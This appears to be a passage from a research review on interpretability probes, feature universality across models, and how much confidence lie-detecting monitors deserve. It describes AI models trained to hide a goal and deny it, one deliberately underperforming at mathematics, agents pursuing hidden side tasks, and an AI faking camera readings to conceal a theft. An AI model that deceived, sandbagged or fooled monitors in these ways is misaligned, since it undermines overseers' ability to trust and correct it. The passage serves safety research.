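In one experiment, the methods had to pick which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. Canavan and colleagues then added a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and changing its tense changed most by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the character reduced accuracy the most because the model represents agreement more prominently than punctuation or tense.

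The problem was worse with political statements from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether each statement was accurate, all but one type of method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Someone who had tested these methods only on political leaning would have thought they worked very well.

They also tested whether the methods could find malicious computer commands after training on examples that were almost all safe, as a real monitor might have to. When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, only one method scored above 0.75, a probe trained on an unrelated set of easy, labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It scored 0.87 on the bigger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. The final test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, and the methods were about as confident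 about the opinions as about the mathematics.

Two attempted remedies, combining many probes and adding some labelled easy examples, helped in places but not reliably. These results count against the claim that existing methods usually work, at least under conditions like these. They are much weaker evidence about whether a better method exists, since Canavan and colleagues did not test more demanding consistency checks or methods that retrain the whole model. Unreliability is also a practical danger, because people would most want to use these methods where they have no correct answers, and there a method could fail without anyone noticing.

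### The hard case and its stand-ins

None of these experiments uses questions whose answers no human can check. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they would have no way to score the results on such questions. Their hard questions, such as sums of larger numbers, are hard only relative to the others, and the researchers knew every answer. They hid the answers from the probe to imitate a situation in which nobody has them.

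The stand-ins are also easier because Bob follows a simple rule, and his name in the prompt indicates when to apply it. Nothing in the experiment makes Bob's answers easier to compute than the truth, whereas the breaker's worst cases depend on a human simulator that is much simpler than a translator. The agreeing character in Canavan and colleagues' experiment is closer to a human simulator, because the competing property is somebody's opinion, and this character did more damage.

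In the worst case considered by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the AI has disconnected the cameras and controls from the world and replaced them with a convincing simulation. No further action by the people outside would then reveal that the diamond had been stolen. In a discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, Christiano maintains that there can still be an unambiguous fact about whether the diamond is in the room, but an experimenter in that position couldn't use that fact to score a probe.

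The center has proposed toy problems that share more of the vault's structure. In one, a robot pushes colored rocks and a diamond around a grid, and a predictor forecasts the readings from two cameras and a pressure plate. A rock of the right color and weight can produce the same readings as the diamond. Experimenters could check every answer, because they run the grid. But the center expects simple training to succeed on these problems, since there is little reason for the human simulator to be easier to learn than the direct translator. If a success has a probability of 0.95 when ELK is solvable in the worst case and 0.9 when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.06. The center is more interested in whether its own plan, which relies on telling mechanisms apart, can solve them, because it thinks such a method would have a fair chance of working on harder cases too.

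### Average-case and worst-case claims

The average-case claim is that some method gets honest answers from most of the models developers actually train, while the worst-case claim is that some method does so for any model training could produce.

Suppose a probe had worked perfectly on all 96 of Mallen and colleagues' models. These came from eight base models, six of them from one family, so they should count as at most eight independent cases. Eight successes would have a probability of 0.66 if the probe works on 95% of such models and 0.004 if it works on half, so the results would favor the 95% claim over the 50% claim by about 170 to 1.

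One hypothesis about the worst case is that the probe works on every possible model. Another is that it works on every model except those in which translation is far more complicated than imitating a person. If none of the eight base models is of that kind, eight successes are certain under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and testing another thousand similar models wouldn't change it. To learn anything about the worst case, researchers would have to build a model in which the human simulator has the advantage, or find a theoretical reason why no such model can arise.

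A worst-case counterexample has equally little effect on the average-case claim. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on easy questions whose answers people could trust. This is the builder's opening strategy and the first one that the breaker defeated, but the probes still worked fairly well. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model on evaluators of varying quality, then asking it for the answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. Some contest entrants had suggested much the same thing, and the center objected that a model may behave badly when asked to satisfy an evaluator better than any that training could have included. That is a good reason not to call the method a worst-case solution, but it doesn't show that the method will fail on the next model trained.

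A developer who wants to spot-check a chatbot's answers may need only the average-case claim. That claim isn't enough in the vault, because the AI searches for actions whose results look good, and a search can turn up rare failures. Suppose a reporter wrongly approves one action sequence in a million. An AI that considers 10 million sequences will find about ten of these. If protecting the diamond is difficult and faking it is easy, the sequence that looks best may well be one of the ten.

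The Fermat test has the same weakness. Below 10<sup>16</sup> there is only about one Carmichael number for every billion primes, so a random number in that range that passes the test for every a is almost certainly prime. But a search for multiples of 3 greater than 3 that pass will find only Carmichael numbers, beginning with 561.

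## Universality of features: comparisons and interventions across models

The probes that found correct answers in "Bob's" activations came from altered copies of eight language models. Whether such a method would work on a ninth depends partly on how similar neural networks are internally, which is the subject of the universality hypothesis. Since 2020, researchers have compared many pairs of networks and found anything from close agreement to almost none. Much of this conflict arises because researchers use "universality" to mean four different claims.

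### Four versions of the hypothesis

Suppose two language models both have features for the months of the year.

- Their geometry is similar if the features have the same relations to one another in both models, for example if the months form a circle in each.
- Their individual features match if each model has a feature that is active on the same mentions of March.
- Their features are interchangeable if you can replace the second model's value for March with the first model's and the second model carries on as before.
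- Their algorithms are the same if both models use the months in the same way to work out, say, which month comes two after March.

The claims get stronger roughly in this order, and evidence for one doesn't establish the next.

Olah and colleagues recognized part of this problem in 2020. They pointed out that a fur detector and a dog-body detector would be highly correlated, because dogs have fur, although they are different features. They wanted researchers to characterize several features, show that exactly those features form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them. Their evidence at the time was two recurring features, the curve detector and the high-low frequency detector, which responds where fine texture meets coarse texture. On this evidence they suspected that the hypothesis was "likely true".

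They didn't think circuits research depended on universality. If universality were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models, much as biologists might study only a few species if every species had completely different cells.

### Comparing lists of features

Single neurons are a poor basis for comparing networks. In one image network, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detected cars, but the next layer spread the same information over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Most recent studies therefore use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE's encoder represents a network's activations as a combination of a few candidate features from a large learned list, and its decoder adds up the directions of those features to reconstruct the activations.

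Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether different models arrange their features similarly. They ran the same text through two models and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity was most correlated with it. They then measured how well the two arrangements matched, ignoring rotations. Between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, one measure gave 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. A second measure, which compares the distances between features, gave 0.195, which is far above the 0.0004 for shuffled pairs but not a close match.

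These scores cover only the feature pairs left after filtering, usually about 20% of them. Lan and colleagues dropped features that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, and pairs that had none of their five strongest words in common. The results also varied by topic. In two Pythia models, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 when shuffled. In two Gemma models, 21 features for countries scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 when shuffled, a difference that could be due to chance. Every comparison was between models of the same family that split text into words and word fragments in the same way.

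In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared networks that differ more. Pythia-160M is a Transformer, the design behind most language models, which can access earlier words directly. Mamba-130M instead carries information forward in a running summary. For each Pythia feature, they searched the almost 590,000 features across all 24 layers of Mamba for the one whose activity correlated most with it over a million tokens (words or pieces of words). They also repeated the search with smaller changes to see how much each one mattered.

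| Original Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A retrained autoencoder on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| An autoencoder on a Pythia model trained from another random seed | 0.725 |
| Autoencoders on Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random features | below 0.196 |

Retraining the autoencoder on the same model lowers the similarity score from 1 by 0.194. Using a new Pythia model lowers it by another 0.081, and switching to the Mamba architecture lowers it by another 0.044. If these effects are additive, retraining the autoencoder accounts for about 60% of the apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba.

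More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Matched features also tended to sit at the same relative depth, so a feature from layer 4 of Pythia's 12 usually matched one from around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. This is strong evidence that these two models have matching features. But both models learned from the same text, divided into the same tokens, so they differed in little besides architecture.

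*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained a single autoencoder on three image models at once. DinoV2 was trained on images alone, SigLIP on images with captions, and ViT on labelled images. At each training step, the autoencoder encoded one model's activations as a few concepts from a list of 6,144, and was trained to reconstruct all three models' activations from those same concepts.

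More than 1,000 concepts were active about equally often in all three models (DinoV2, SigLIP and ViT), but often not at the same places in the same images. When a concept was active in DinoV2, it was active at the same place in the same image in the other two models only about 27% of the time on average. The figures for SigLIP and ViT were 34% and 33%. For the 100 or so most important concepts, the rate was 50–80%. A few concepts were mostly specific to one model, including geometric ones in DinoV2 and ones related to text in SigLIP.

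The training method favors shared concepts, because a concept that helps reconstruct the activations of three models reduces the error more than one that helps with a single model. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore checked how many of the shared concepts also appeared when they trained an autoencoder on each model separately. Only 23% did for SigLIP, 26% for DinoV2 and 38% for ViT, compared with none for random directions. So one set of concepts can describe all three models, but it differs considerably from the sets found by training on each model alone.

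### One network, two lists

Differences between two lists of features don't always reflect differences between two networks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. When each list had about 131,000 features from part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both. A blog post from EleutherAI, where both researchers work, reported an overlap of about 53% in similar experiments. The overlap was higher for shorter lists, and many features that appeared in only one list still had a clear meaning.

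Failing to find a matching feature in a second network is weak evidence that the network lacks it, because the autoencoder may miss features the network has. Suppose the autoencoder has only a 30% chance of listing the feature if the network has it, and a 2% chance of producing a false match if the network doesn't. Finding no match then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.98, or about 0.7, which lowers a credence of 0.5 that the network has the feature to only 0.42. Finding a match has a ratio of 15 and raises the same credence to 0.94. The 2% is invented, and the strength of a positive result depends heavily on it. If the tool easily produced false matches, finding a match would be just as weak as evidence.

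Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model really uses. One autoencoder may have a single feature for Einstein where another combines "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" to describe the same activations. Whether two networks appear to have the same features may therefore depend on the number of features in each autoencoder and the type of autoencoder used. Paulo and Belrose found that an older type gave more stable sets of features than the then state-of-the-art type.

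### Moving features between networks

A stricter test is to use one network's features in another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) did this with nine versions of the small language model Pythia-70m that differ only in random seed. McCann took an autoencoder trained on one version and used it to rebuild the activations of the others. The score is explained variance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The mean score ranged from 0.75 to −2.11 across layers and was negative in most of them.

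McCann then calculated the rotation that best aligned each version's activations with those of the first. After this correction, the same autoencoder scored between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. McCann concludes that the features are universal, but only up to a rotation.

Needing a rotation shouldn't count against universality. In a network of this kind, you can rotate the activations and adjust the weights to compensate, and the outputs stay almost the same, so little in training favors one orientation over another.

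However, the scores after rotation are weaker evidence of shared features than they seem. In a much smaller network that McCann trained to track brackets, rotated activations scored between 0.976 and 0.990, while random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98. A high score thus requires little more than similar averages and correlations, and a rotation can produce much of that similarity even when no individual features match.

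Checking whether the same feature is active on the same words is more informative. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. The features do agree, but much of each feature's activity still differs. These averages are lower than the 0.725 that Wang and colleagues found for two versions of Pythia-160M, partly because they picked the best match from a very large number of features, while McCann tested whether one particular feature behaved the same way.

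McCann also tried to transfer steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a network's activations to change its output, for instance to make it more positive. Without a rotation, vectors from one version disturbed the other versions' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as they disturbed the original version's. McCann predicts that rotating the vectors first would improve the transfer. Steering with rotated vectors would be a better test than reconstruction because it would show whether a direction has the same effect in both networks.

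Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested interchangeability more directly, although they swapped features between languages within each model, not between models. Five models solved the same school mathematics problems in six languages. If a feature was active for a problem in both German and French, for example, they could replace its value in one language with its value in the other and measure how much the model's next-token prediction changed.

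They did this with two autoencoders, an ordinary one and one that also had to give the same problem similar features in every language. The second increased geometric similarity at nearly every layer they tested, but its effect on the swaps depended on the model.

| Model family | Layers where swaps became less disruptive |
|---|---|
| Qwen (two models) | 25 of 25 |
| Llama | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma | 0 of 16 |

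In Gemma, the similarity score rose by 0.25 to 0.41, but the swaps became more disruptive at every layer. Gemma's ordinary autoencoder already used about 90% of the same features in both languages, so there may have been little left to improve. Llama had the largest increase in similarity, up to 0.67, but its swaps became less disruptive at fewer than half of its layers.

The swaps cover only problems that a model solved in all six languages, which left 60 of 250 for Llama. The experiment still shows that features can be more geometrically similar without being more interchangeable, even within one network. More can differ between two networks, so showing that their features are interchangeable requires swapping them, even if their similarity score is high.

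### Same answers, different algorithms

Neural networks don't always learn the same algorithm for the same task, even in simple arithmetic. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could change which algorithm it learned from the same examples of modular addition (addition on a clock face, where 8 + 7 = 3).

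Both of the networks' main algorithms place the numbers around a circle. The "clock" algorithm adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. These add up to 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, the position of 3. The "pizza" algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers. All pairs with the same total have their midpoints on one line through the center, like a cut across a pizza, so the line identifies the answer. This method fails when the numbers are opposite each other, such as 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the center whatever the total is. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. Someone who assumed every network used the clock algorithm would not know to check such pairs.

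In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks on group operations, which generalize addition to things like rearranging a set of objects. The networks all used circuits from one family, but which of these circuits a network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. According to Lan and colleagues, the paper distinguishes strong universality, in which similarly trained models develop the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which they share underlying principles but may implement them quite differently.

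McCann's bracket-tracking networks show how large this difference can be. Their outputs were nearly identical, but McCann could not reliably use one network to predict how much each of ten components mattered in another. The correlation between predicted and measured importance was 0.52 to 0.69, below the target of 0.99 set in advance. Measurements from one network gave some information about another but could not replace examining it directly.

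Larger models show the same pattern. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers differently depending on their family. In the Qwen family, a few attention heads (components that move information between words) supply the relevant signal. In other families, the information appears much earlier and is spread over many components.

There is also good evidence that different models share algorithms. Wang and colleagues looked in Mamba for induction circuits, which continue repeated text. If a passage has mentioned "Ms Alvarez", such a circuit helps the model predict "Alvarez" after the next "Ms". They found a circuit with much the same structure as in Transformers, except that Mamba stores information about a word at the position of the following word. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, calls a resemblance in internal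 structure relational and a resemblance in location positional. Mamba's circuit has a close relational resemblance to a Transformer's, but someone who looked for each piece of information in exactly the same position would miss it.

The strongest evidence for universality comes from the vision models in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, where a few hundred shared features preserved most of the circuits' accuracy in both models of a pair. This result tests what the features do, which correlations can't. But the method learns the features from both models together, so it may favor shared ones, as universal autoencoders may. The result therefore shows that a shared account of the computation can work well, though a different account might still fit each model better.

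### How many independent networks?

Finding a feature in one network after another is enumerative induction, like checking a conjecture about whole numbers case by case. In both, the cases may be nearly the same. Most language models learn from overlapping web text and have similar architectures and training objectives, so if one has a feature, the next is likely to have it too, even if a network built differently would not.

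The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as a set of correlated ones. Suppose you average n measurements that are equally variable, and every two of them have correlation r. The variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of a single measurement. With m independent measurements it would be 1/m times. Setting the two equal gives

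m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With 20 models and a correlation of 0.8, that is 20/16.2, or about 1.2.

| Correlation between models | Effective sample size of 20 models | Limit with any number of models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Dependence between networks can greatly reduce how much their results should raise confidence. In the invented example of curve detectors, finding them in one new network had a likelihood ratio of 3 and raised the credence in universality from 0.2 to 0.43. Twenty independent successes would have a ratio of 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion. If the 20 networks provide only as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones, the ratio is roughly 3<sup>1.2</sup>, or about 3.7, and the other 19 networks together raise the credence only from 0.43 to about 0.48.

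The correlation of 0.8 is an illustration, and the right figure depends on the population the claim covers. McCann's nine random seeds are nine fairly independent cases for a claim about all versions of Pythia-70m, but closer to one case for a claim about language models in general. Defenders of universality can reasonably reply that they care about the models companies build, and that if those models all learn from similar data, shared data is part of the explanation and not a flaw in the evidence. That reply works for the narrower claim, but it gives no assurance about a future model with a new architecture or kind of training.

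In the table, two systems with a correlation of 0.2 have an effective sample size of 1.7, which is larger than that of twenty systems with a correlation of 0.8. Comparing two very different systems can therefore provide more evidence than adding another dozen similar ones. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Extended Abstract for "Linguistic Universals"*, propose a comparison of this kind between models that are each trained on a single language. The models would share an architecture but not their training text.

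Brains differ from artificial networks more than those networks differ from each other. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality if artificial networks predicted an unknown feature that biologists then found. They mentioned that some neuroscientists considered high-low frequency detectors a candidate. Lan and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found such detectors in the visual cortex of mice. A mouse's brain has a very different architecture and never trained on labelled photographs, so this one case deserves more weight than finding the detectors in several more image networks would. It supports universality for simple visual features, which any system that processes natural scenes may need. It is much weaker evidence about the features that language models use for abstract ideas.

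### Similarity that comes from the tool

A comparison can also find agreement that comes from the data rather than from the networks. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* raises the worry that autoencoders recover features of the data and not of the model. Text has its own structure, such as rare words and words that appear together, and a network's activations carry traces of it whether or not the network uses it.

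Networks with random weights can serve as a control because they have learned nothing, so any features found in them come from the data, the architecture or the tool. Lan and colleagues report that Thomas Heap and colleagues found interpretable features even with autoencoders trained on random Transformers, although these tend to be simple features that respond to a single word. In Lan and colleagues' test, autoencoders explained on average 71% of the variance in a randomized Pythia-70m and 75% in the trained one. Good reconstruction and interpretable features are therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned.

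The similarity scores did better on this test. When Lan and colleagues compared features from the trained network with features from the randomized one, the scores were very low, and only about 1% of pairs passed the filters. If the structure of text alone had produced the earlier scores, these should have been high too. However, the comparison was not very sensitive. The autoencoders had seen about 1% as much data as the best public ones, and only 2–4% of pairs passed even when both networks were trained. Two such autoencoders trained with different seeds on the same layer of the same network scored only 0.376 on average.

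Wang and colleagues' baseline addresses a different problem, which is that the best of 590,000 correlations will be fairly high even if every feature is random. With their random features, the figure is 0.196. But the baseline uses a random autoencoder, not one trained on a random network, so we can't tell from it how much of the 0.681 comes from simple word detectors like those Heap and colleagues found. Comparing against autoencoders trained on a randomized Mamba would be a stricter test.

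McCann's results include a similarity that is probably not real. Before any rotation, at least 99% of the features in Pythia-70m's middle layers had a counterpart in another version that pointed in a similar direction. The average cosine similarity of the matches was between 0.91 and 0.93, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Other researchers have treated figures like these as evidence of universality, but McCann attributes them to the decoders lining up while the encoders read from a rotated frame.

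That is hard to reconcile with a random rotation between the networks, which should rotate the decoder's directions too. Among 4,096 unrelated directions in a 512-dimensional space, the best match for a given direction would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.16. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights and stayed close to them, in which case the match would come entirely from the autoencoders. Training each one from different starting weights would be an easy test.

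Defenders of universality can point out that autoencoders hide similarity between networks as well as creating it. Two autoencoders for the same network disagree about many features, so some of the disagreement between networks must also come from the autoencoders. Wang and colleagues' table supports this, because most of the shortfall was already there when only the autoencoder had changed. Low scores therefore shouldn't be treated as refutations of universality, though they don't confirm it either. This caution applies only to studies that use autoencoders, and not to the clock and pizza algorithms, which were learned by networks small enough for researchers to analyse their calculations directly.

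### When the hypothesis changes

Supporters of universality have often responded to a negative result by weakening the claim. Instead of claiming that models learn the same features, they claimed that the features match after a rotation. Lan and colleagues' version requires only that the features which do match are related to one another in similar ways in both models, even if the models' full sets of features differ. Similarly, the claim that models learn the same circuits became the claim that their circuits share the same underlying principles. Each weaker claim may be true, but its supporters shouldn't be as confident in it as they were in the original claim before the negative result.

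An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose you give a credence of 0.3 to the features matching without any rotation, 0.3 to their matching only after a rotation, and 0.4 to their not matching. Your credence in the broader claim that they match after some rotation, possibly none, is then 0.6. If an experiment rules out the first possibility and is neutral between the other two, your credence in the broader claim falls to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The experiment doesn't refute the broader claim, but it eliminates one of the two ways the claim could be true.

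Here the defenders can reasonably answer that anyone who knew these networks can work equally well in any orientation should have given the unrotated version almost no credence from the start. If that version had a probability of 0.01 and the rotated one 0.59, ruling out the first hardly changes the total. Retreating to a weaker claim should lower confidence only slightly when there was an independent reason to expect the weaker claim. The move from the same circuits to the same principles is harder to defend, because "principles" is vague enough to cover almost any two networks that solve the same problem.

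A weakened claim also needs new tests that it could fail. *Features of SAEs are universal* (McCann, 2026), a post about the experiments, gives one. The rotation account would be false if rotating the activations didn't improve reconstruction for models with 10 billion parameters or more. Stating this in advance is useful, but the test is easy to pass, because the scores without rotation were mostly below zero and almost any sensible alignment would improve them. A prediction that the same features will be active on the same words, with a correlation above some stated value, would be much easier to fail.

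The claim about geometry now has good support for related models, mainly in their middle layers and among the features that survive the filters. There is also good support for the claim that many individual features have counterparts in other models. Over half of Pythia's features had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.7, but the comparisons don't justify "all", and whether they justify "most" depends on the threshold. Interchangeability between separately trained networks remains largely open, because reconstruction after a rotation is too easy a test and the language swaps took place inside single models. The claim that networks learn the same algorithms is false in general, though it may hold within a model family or for a particular task.

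If researchers find a feature in one model that is active when the model gives false answers, they can reasonably look for a counterpart in a similar model. They would need to fit a rotation, check that the two features are active on the same texts, and then change the counterpart's value to see whether the second model's answers change as expected. To rely on the circuit that uses the feature, they would have to work it out again in the second model.

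## Combining the evidence and deciding how much confidence is enough

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a lie-detecting probe will still work in the next, larger model. The evidence includes trends across models, experiments on models trained to keep secrets, and a record of earlier probes that scored well until someone tested them on unfamiliar lies. The developer must combine this evidence into one credence and decide whether it is high enough to act on.

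### Fixing the claim

The claim "this kind of probe will detect falsehoods in the next, larger model" could mean many things. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on FIBS, a collection of 163,016 conversations labelled for knowing falsehoods, then used them to monitor AI agents. Some of the agents had instructions to pursue a hidden side task alongside an ordinary one. Each probe's score was the probability that it ranks a random hidden-task step above a random harmless step.

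By this score, almost every probe did better in larger models of the Qwen and Nemotron families. But a working monitor also needs an alarm threshold. The axial probe is a small network that reads several layers and words together. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless steps raised an alarm, it caught 75% of hidden-task steps in a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters and 50% in one with 397 billion. So the same experiments could support or undermine the conjecture that probes improve with model size, depending on the measure.

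The claim also has to be worded so that it is clear in advance which failures count against it. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the axial probe on eight models that had been trained in other ways to have a hidden goal and deny it. The probe scored poorly (0.63) on one model, which deliberately underperforms at mathematics. They argue that this model may not believe it has the goal, and the score rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. They may be right, but if that explanation can excuse any miss, almost no result could count against the claim.

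A testable version would be that, in the next Qwen model with more than 397 billion parameters, an axial probe trained on FIBS using the published recipe will have a median score of at least 0.8 on ten new hidden goals. Outsiders would choose the goals, every miss would count, and the model's lies and honest denials would have the same wording.

### From prior odds to a credence

We can estimate prior odds from how earlier probes performed on unfamiliar lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine probes on a model playing characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Four of the nine scored above 0.8 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt, so that the prompt didn't indicate which answers were false. That suggests prior odds of 4 to 5, or a credence of 0.44. The comparison is rough, because role-play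 differs from hiding a goal and some of the probes were trained on nearly the same data.

The likelihood ratios below are illustrative, but the results they describe are real.

High accuracy is weak evidence that a probe tracks the truth if a probe tracking something else would probably score about as well, because the likelihood ratio is then close to 1. In the game used in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a model should tell a secret bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true answer is always the answer the game calls for, so a probe fitted on those trials could be tracking either. Two such probes were both 100% accurate on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer between lies about geography, science and history, but warns that the probe may have learned the template that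 all the lies shared.

**The trend with size.** In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models told to lie, and found that all four worked better on more capable models. The trend in Hollinsworth and colleagues' agents also comes from models following instructions. If instructed lies are a poor guide to hidden goals, both results mislead for the same reason, so they should count as one piece of evidence. A likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, seems reasonable for the two together.

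**Hidden goals.** Seven of the eight hidden-goal models scored above 0.8. Suppose each model had an 80% chance of doing so if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Each success then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and the miss has a ratio of 1/3, which multiply to about 43 if the results are independent. But all eight models are versions of one Qwen model, and seven came from Cooney and colleagues. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the eight models count as about 1.8 independent ones, which reduces the combined ratio to 43<sup>1.8/8</sup>, or about 2.3.

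Cooney and colleagues had found that three older detectors (two probes and a classifier based on answer probabilities) scored 0.87 to 0.93 on prompted lies but only 0.62 to 0.75 on the team's hidden-goal models. The lower scores show that the test was hard, which is a reason not to set the 0.4 any higher. They shouldn't also count as separate evidence against the claim, which is about a different probe.

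*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a probe that was nearly perfect on the kind of lie it was trained on but scored about 0.28 on other falsehoods. Training on all the kinds together fixed this. Von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the instructions demanded a false answer, and their new probe scored 0.976 in the role-play test. FIBS draws on 28 families of conversations, so it should also benefit from broader training. Together, these results might have a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

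**Damage from later training.** Jayabahu cites an experiment on four models in which probes' average score outside their own domain fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, even though the training never targeted the probes. The next large model will probably undergo a lot of reinforcement learning. If this result had a probability of 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false, its likelihood ratio is 0.625.

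| | Every result counted separately | Related results merged |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Trend with size | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Hidden goals | 43 | 2.3 |
| Broader training | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Later training | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| **Final odds** | 108 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| **Credence** | 0.99 | 0.72 |

Both columns use the same experiments. The first reaches near certainty mostly by treating eight versions of one model as eight independent witnesses.

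The 0.72 depends on several guesses, so we should see what happens when they change.

| Change to the merged calculation | Credence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| Prior odds of 1 to 4 | 0.45 |
| Correlation of 0.8 between the hidden-goal models | 0.67 |
| Correlation of 0.2 between them | 0.84 |
| Each hidden-goal success 60% likely even if the claim is false | 0.60 |
| Required score of 0.9 instead of 0.8 | 0.15 |

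The last row applies the same evidence to a stricter claim. Only one of the nine earlier probes scored above 0.9, and only five of the eight hidden-goal models gave scores that high, so both the prior and the likelihood ratio fall. If a researcher says that the probe "will probably work" without giving a required score, their credence could be 0.72 or 0.15. For the claim as worded, a credence from about 0.45 to 0.85 is defensible.

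### Believing a claim and relying on it

Whether 0.72 is enough depends on the decision. Suppose that relying on the claim brings a benefit B if it is true and a cost C if it is false. With credence p, the expected gain is pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive when

p > C/(B + C)

If a research group is deciding whether to spend a few months improving these probes, and success would be worth 20 times what the work costs, then B = 20 and C = 1, and the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. Christiano's 10% for the Alignment Research Center's most ambitious goals would exceed that. For a company that would use the probe as its only safeguard on a powerful system, with B = 1 and C = 1,000, the threshold is 99.9%.

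Every credence in the second table is above 5% and below 99.9%, so the research is worth doing and the probe should not be the only safeguard, whichever of the table's values is right. More careful estimates would matter for decisions with thresholds between 5% and 99.9%, such as whether to use the probe's alarms to choose which conversations a person reviews.

Doctors have had a version of this rule for about 50 years. When the harms of each error are hard to measure, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, recommend starting with the probability and working out how the harms would have to compare to justify treatment. In their example, a healthy patient with bacteria in the urine but no symptoms has about a 6% chance of developing symptoms. Since 0.94/0.06 is about 16, antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat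 someone who needs them is at least 16 times as bad as treating someone who doesn't. Nixon and colleagues judge that it isn't. Similarly, someone with a credence of 0.72 in the probe should rely on it only if the harm of being wrong would be at most 2.6 times the benefit of being right.

The probe's benefit depends on how much it improves on the next best option. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried comparing how likely each model was to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether it had been truthful. On the eight hidden-goal models, this method had a median score of 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe, so the probe could work as claimed and still add almost nothing on that task.

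Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that such considerations are part of science. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin requires more confidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because a mistake would be worse. One objection is that scientists should only report how strong the evidence is and let others decide. Rudner replied that reporting a probability already means accepting the hypothesis that the evidence is that strong. This is true, but publishing the credence separately from the decision is still useful, because a research group and a company can then apply their own thresholds to the same number.

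Cooney and colleagues similarly distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they help as one auditing tool among many. The strong hope is that they support at least 95% confidence in claims about a model's beliefs, such as the claim that it does not believe it has a certain goal. Acting on a claim requires that much confidence when being wrong would do 19 times as much harm as being right would do good. They think the weak hope is plausible and the strong one is far beyond current methods.

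Reaching 99.9% is harder still, because the analysis itself may contain a mistake. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* points out that even mathematical proofs have an error rate, which limits confidence about very rare events. Experiments with probes surely have a higher error rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold, and correcting it cut the detection rate from at least 96% to 73.2%. If there is a 2% chance of a mistake that would leave the claim at even odds, the analysis alone cannot justify more than 99% confidence.

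It may be easier to lower the threshold than to reach it. If the company adds other safeguards and can switch the system off quickly, so that a failure does 10 units of harm instead of 1,000, the threshold falls to 91%.

### Exceptions reached through optimization

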